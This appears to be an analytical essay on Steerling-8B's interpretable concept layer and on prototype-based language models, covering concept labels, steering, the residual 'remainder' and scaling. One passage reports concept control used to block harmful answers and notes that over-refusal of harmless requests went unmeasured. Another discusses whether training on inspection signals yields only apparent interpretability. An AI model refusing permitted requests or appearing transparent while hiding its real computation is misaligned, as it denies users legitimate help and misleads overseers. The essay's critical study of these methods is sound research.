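The final labels are noisy. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each label fitted its chunk, and the average was 2.94. A score of 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

Guide Labs also tested whether people recognise the concepts. It showed nine people lists of words that were unusually common in chunks with a given concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and that they were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less. These results are good evidence that the names describe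 the text, but neither study tested the units inside Steerling.

A label applies to a whole chunk, not to a particular token. If the model gives concept c the probability pₜ at token t, training compares the label with the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·(1 − p₃)·…

In a chunk of 150 tokens, P is about 0.95 if one token has a probability of 0.95 and the others have 0, but also if every token has a probability of 0.02. The concept labels therefore don't determine which words activate a concept.

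### From concepts to the next token

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an early version of the design. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, which the network computes at every token, and a fixed vector called its embedding. The model multiplies each embedding by the concept's activation and adds up the results. Besides the known concepts, which have labels, the model learns about 100,000 discovered concepts without labels.

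In the early design, these two sums replaced the hidden state completely. The released model adds a remainder, a kind of residual channel:

h = known + discovered + remainder

The remainder is whatever is left of h after subtracting the other two parts. Because the output layer is linear, each part makes a separate contribution to every token's score. For a concept with activation a and embedding K, and a token with output weights w, the contribution is

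a · (K·w)

Suppose the model has written "ice" and is choosing between "cream" and "storm". With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

| Part | Activation | Added to "cream" | Added to "storm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desserts (known) | 0.8 | +2.4 | −0.8 |
| Weather (known) | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| All discovered concepts | | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Remainder | | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Total | | 4.1 | 1.1 |

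The explanation for "cream" is mainly the concept "desserts", which contributes +2.4. At most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can contribute at a time. A concept's contribution to a longer passage is the sum of its contributions to the passage's tokens.

In an example from Guide Labs, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling recommends diversifying. The strongest concepts for one part of the answer are "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These describe the answer's subject but not the reason for the advice. An answer recommending the single stock might well activate the same two concepts. The computation that led to one recommendation over the other happened in the 32 layers before the concept layer, and the company does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

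The discovered concepts have no names at first. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains that the company names them by the tokens each embedding promotes most strongly. One promotes British spellings, and another words for "you" in six languages. On a measure of coherence computed from the model's vectors, most discovered concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones. A name chosen this way describes a concept's effect on the output, but someone would still have to check what kind of text activates the concept.

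### Suppressing and adding concepts

The simplest way to suppress a concept is to set its activation to 0, as in an intervention on a concept bottleneck model. Doing this to "desserts" in the example lowers the score for "cream" to 1.7 and raises the score for "storm" to 1.9. The model would now write "storm", only because the dessert concept no longer lowers that word's score. Guide Labs saw this effect with a publishing concept, where subtracting the concept promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoint".

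The company therefore lowers only the tokens that the concept promotes:

new score = old score − s · max(0, e·w)

Here e is the concept's embedding scaled to length 1, and s is the strength of the suppression. If the dessert embedding already has length 1 and s is 0.8, "cream" falls to 1.7 and "storm" stays at 1.1. Guide Labs also pushes the hidden state away from the concept in earlier layers.

This formula doesn't contain the concept's activation, so it lowers the scores of dessert words by the same amount whether or not the model was using the concept, as a vocabulary filter would. Successful suppression is therefore useful for controlling the output, but it is weak evidence that the concept caused the original output.

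The same caution applies to a safety test in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). With concept control, the share of harmful prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. Besides suppressing concepts, the company replaced the activation pattern produced by a harmful prompt with the pattern of a refusal, "I cannot help with that". This replacement can work even if nobody knows which concepts led to the harmful answer. The company focused on safety rather than general ability, so the result doesn't show how often the method would make the model refuse harmless requests.

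Developers can also push the model towards a concept by adding the concept's embedding to the hidden state. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this with 100 concepts and found that the chosen concept appeared far more often, while the text kept 84% of its original quality score. But in a later test of 72 concepts on the model before its final stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them.

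Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered added concepts during training. The company then trained it to respond to them, using 400 million tokens, each with a label. The combined score for concept strength and text quality rose from 1.020 to 1.148, on a scale from 0 to 2. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 before this training. The improvement shows that a model can learn to respond to added concepts, but not that it relies on those concepts when nobody adds them.

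### Do the named concepts do the work?

An online forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training activations to match concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts don't affect its decisions. It calls the method an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it.

Taken literally, the objection is wrong about the last step of the calculation, because changing the activation of "desserts" while the other parts stay fixed changes the score for "cream" by a known amount. A weaker version is plausible because the network computes the remainder by subtraction. If the dessert unit fails and outputs 0 instead of 0.8, the remainder's contribution to "cream" rises from 0.3 to 2.7, and the total is still 4.1. The three parts always add up to the original hidden state, even if the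 known concepts are random, so an exact sum is no evidence that the concepts matter. In ordinary use, the model's output is the same as it would be without the concept layer. Guide Labs acknowledges that a large remainder would leave the explanation "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

Training discourages this by randomly dropping the remainder, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. To measure the result, the company computes the share of each token's score that comes from concepts:

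share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |remainder|)

For "cream", the known concepts contribute 2.3 in total, so the share is 3.8/4.1, or 93%. Steerling averages 87.6% on text it had not seen in training. The February announcement gave a figure of over 84%.

This answers only part of the objection, because the share combines known and discovered concepts. If the known concepts contributed 0.1 and the discovered ones 3.7, the share would still be 93%, but the known concepts would explain almost nothing. This is plausible because training pushes the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones leave out. The formula can also hide contributions that cancel. If the known concepts add 5, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the share is 91% even though the net score equals the remainder.

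A more direct test is to remove each part and see how the model's performance changes. Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But a model of about one billion parameters that the company trained without a remainder did much worse. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, compared with 36% for a model with a remainder and 25% for guessing. The remainder may matter more during training than in the finished model, or the benchmarks may not be sensitive to the information it carries.

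The objection is about the known concepts, so the most informative tests would remove all of them while keeping the discovered ones, and then do the reverse. Guide Labs' combined share can't substitute for these tests. If removing the known concepts hardly changed the text, the objection would be right in practice, even if those concepts were accurately named.

The evidence that the concept names are appropriate is better. Guide Labs reports that Steerling scores a text with a known concept higher than a text without it about 96% of the time. The embeddings also tend to promote suitable words. A language model rated the match between concept names and their most promoted tokens at 3.77 out of 5, although no training objective directly required this. These results suggest that many known concepts respond to the right text and push the output in a sensible direction, but they don't show how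 much of the output depends on those concepts.

The match between names and tokens depends on how the company trains the model. For much of training, the company randomly replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, partly to limit leakage. In a small model, phasing out the replacement completely reduced the match from about 3.7 to 2.6 without changing benchmark performance, so benchmarks can't show whether the concepts have kept their meaning.

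### What changes as the models grow

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept layer. Some were ordinary language models that generate text from left to right, and others filled in masked tokens in blocks, as Steerling does. The company concludes that the concept layer lowers performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of model size. One reason to expect this is that the list of concepts stays the same size as the model grows, so the layer takes up a smaller share of the parameters. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model built around a 10-million-parameter network, but only about 4% in Steerling.

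A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, which used about 250 times as much computing as the largest of them. The actual loss was 2.72 (lower is better). The prediction was fairly good for such a large extrapolation, but it doesn't establish that the increase in loss from adding concepts stays fixed. Loss fell faster with computing for the models with concepts than for those without, so if the trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually have the lower loss. The company attributes the faster fall to the smallest models, which the large concept list puts at a disadvantage.

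At eight billion parameters, the company compares Steerling with other developers' models, which differ in data and training as well as concepts:

| Model | Computing used, compared with Steerling | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0% |

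Steerling is competitive with some older models, but LLaDA, which also fills in masked tokens, scored ten points higher using about twice as much compute. Measuring how much of that gap comes from the concept layer would require comparing Steerling with an otherwise identical model that lacks one.

The company also reports that interpretability improves with scale. Larger runs detected concepts more accurately, separated known from discovered concepts better, relied less on the remainder and had concept embeddings that matched the concepts' names more closely. The fitted trends were noisy, explaining 50% to 73% of the variation. They predicted a concept share of 91.9% for Steerling, more than four percentage points above the actual figure. Ismail and colleagues earlier found that concept detection stayed about the same across three model sizes.

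All four measures concern the concept layer. A larger network also does more computation before that layer, and none of the measures tests whether that computation becomes easier to understand. The measures support the claim that the final step becomes more readable, which is narrower than Guide Labs' conclusion that the model becomes easier to understand.

### Prototypes made of text

Steerling can also display training passages that resemble its output. The February announcement says this training data "drove the output", but the June report claims only similarity, not causal influence. A search program finds the passages by comparing vectors, and Steerling does not use them when it generates the text.

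Prototype-based language models are meant to avoid this problem by comparing each input with stored examples as part of the prediction. They classify text, for example to detect propaganda or predict a diagnosis from medical notes. Most score each class with a weighted sum of similarities, as ProtoPNet does, except that a language model turns the whole text into a single vector.

In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) found two places where the explanations don't match this calculation. One is the choice of prototypes to show. Two of the designs they examined, proto-lm and ProtoTEx, display the prototypes most similar to the input and ignore the weights. Suppose one prototype has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, while another has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 2. The first adds 0.45 to the score and the second adds 1.2,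 yet the explanation would rank the first one higher. Negative weights make ranking even harder, because a class can win through evidence against the others.

The other departure is in the text shown for a prototype. A prototype is a learned vector with no text of its own, so the explanation shows the training text whose vector is nearest. The model never uses that text's vector in its calculation. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between the two vectors in proto-lm and ProtoTEx on two datasets and found it was above zero for every prototype.

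The proposed fix, Faithful Alignment, ranks prototypes by the product of weight and similarity and requires all weights to be positive. After training, it also replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training text, as ProtoPNet does with image patches. The text in the explanation then corresponds exactly to a vector the model uses.

The effect on accuracy depends on the design, though Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the loss as minor. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 points for proto-lm and 0.6 for a third design, ProtoPatient, and fell by 2.9 for ProtoTEx. Some of ProtoTEx's losses were much larger. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy with the language model BERT fell from 66.7% to 53.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With the larger Llama 2, ProtoTEx's accuracy on RTE hardly changed (81.0% before and 81.3% after).

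As with images, the repaired explanation still doesn't show why two texts match. Two film reviews might match because both are sarcastic or because both mention the same actor.
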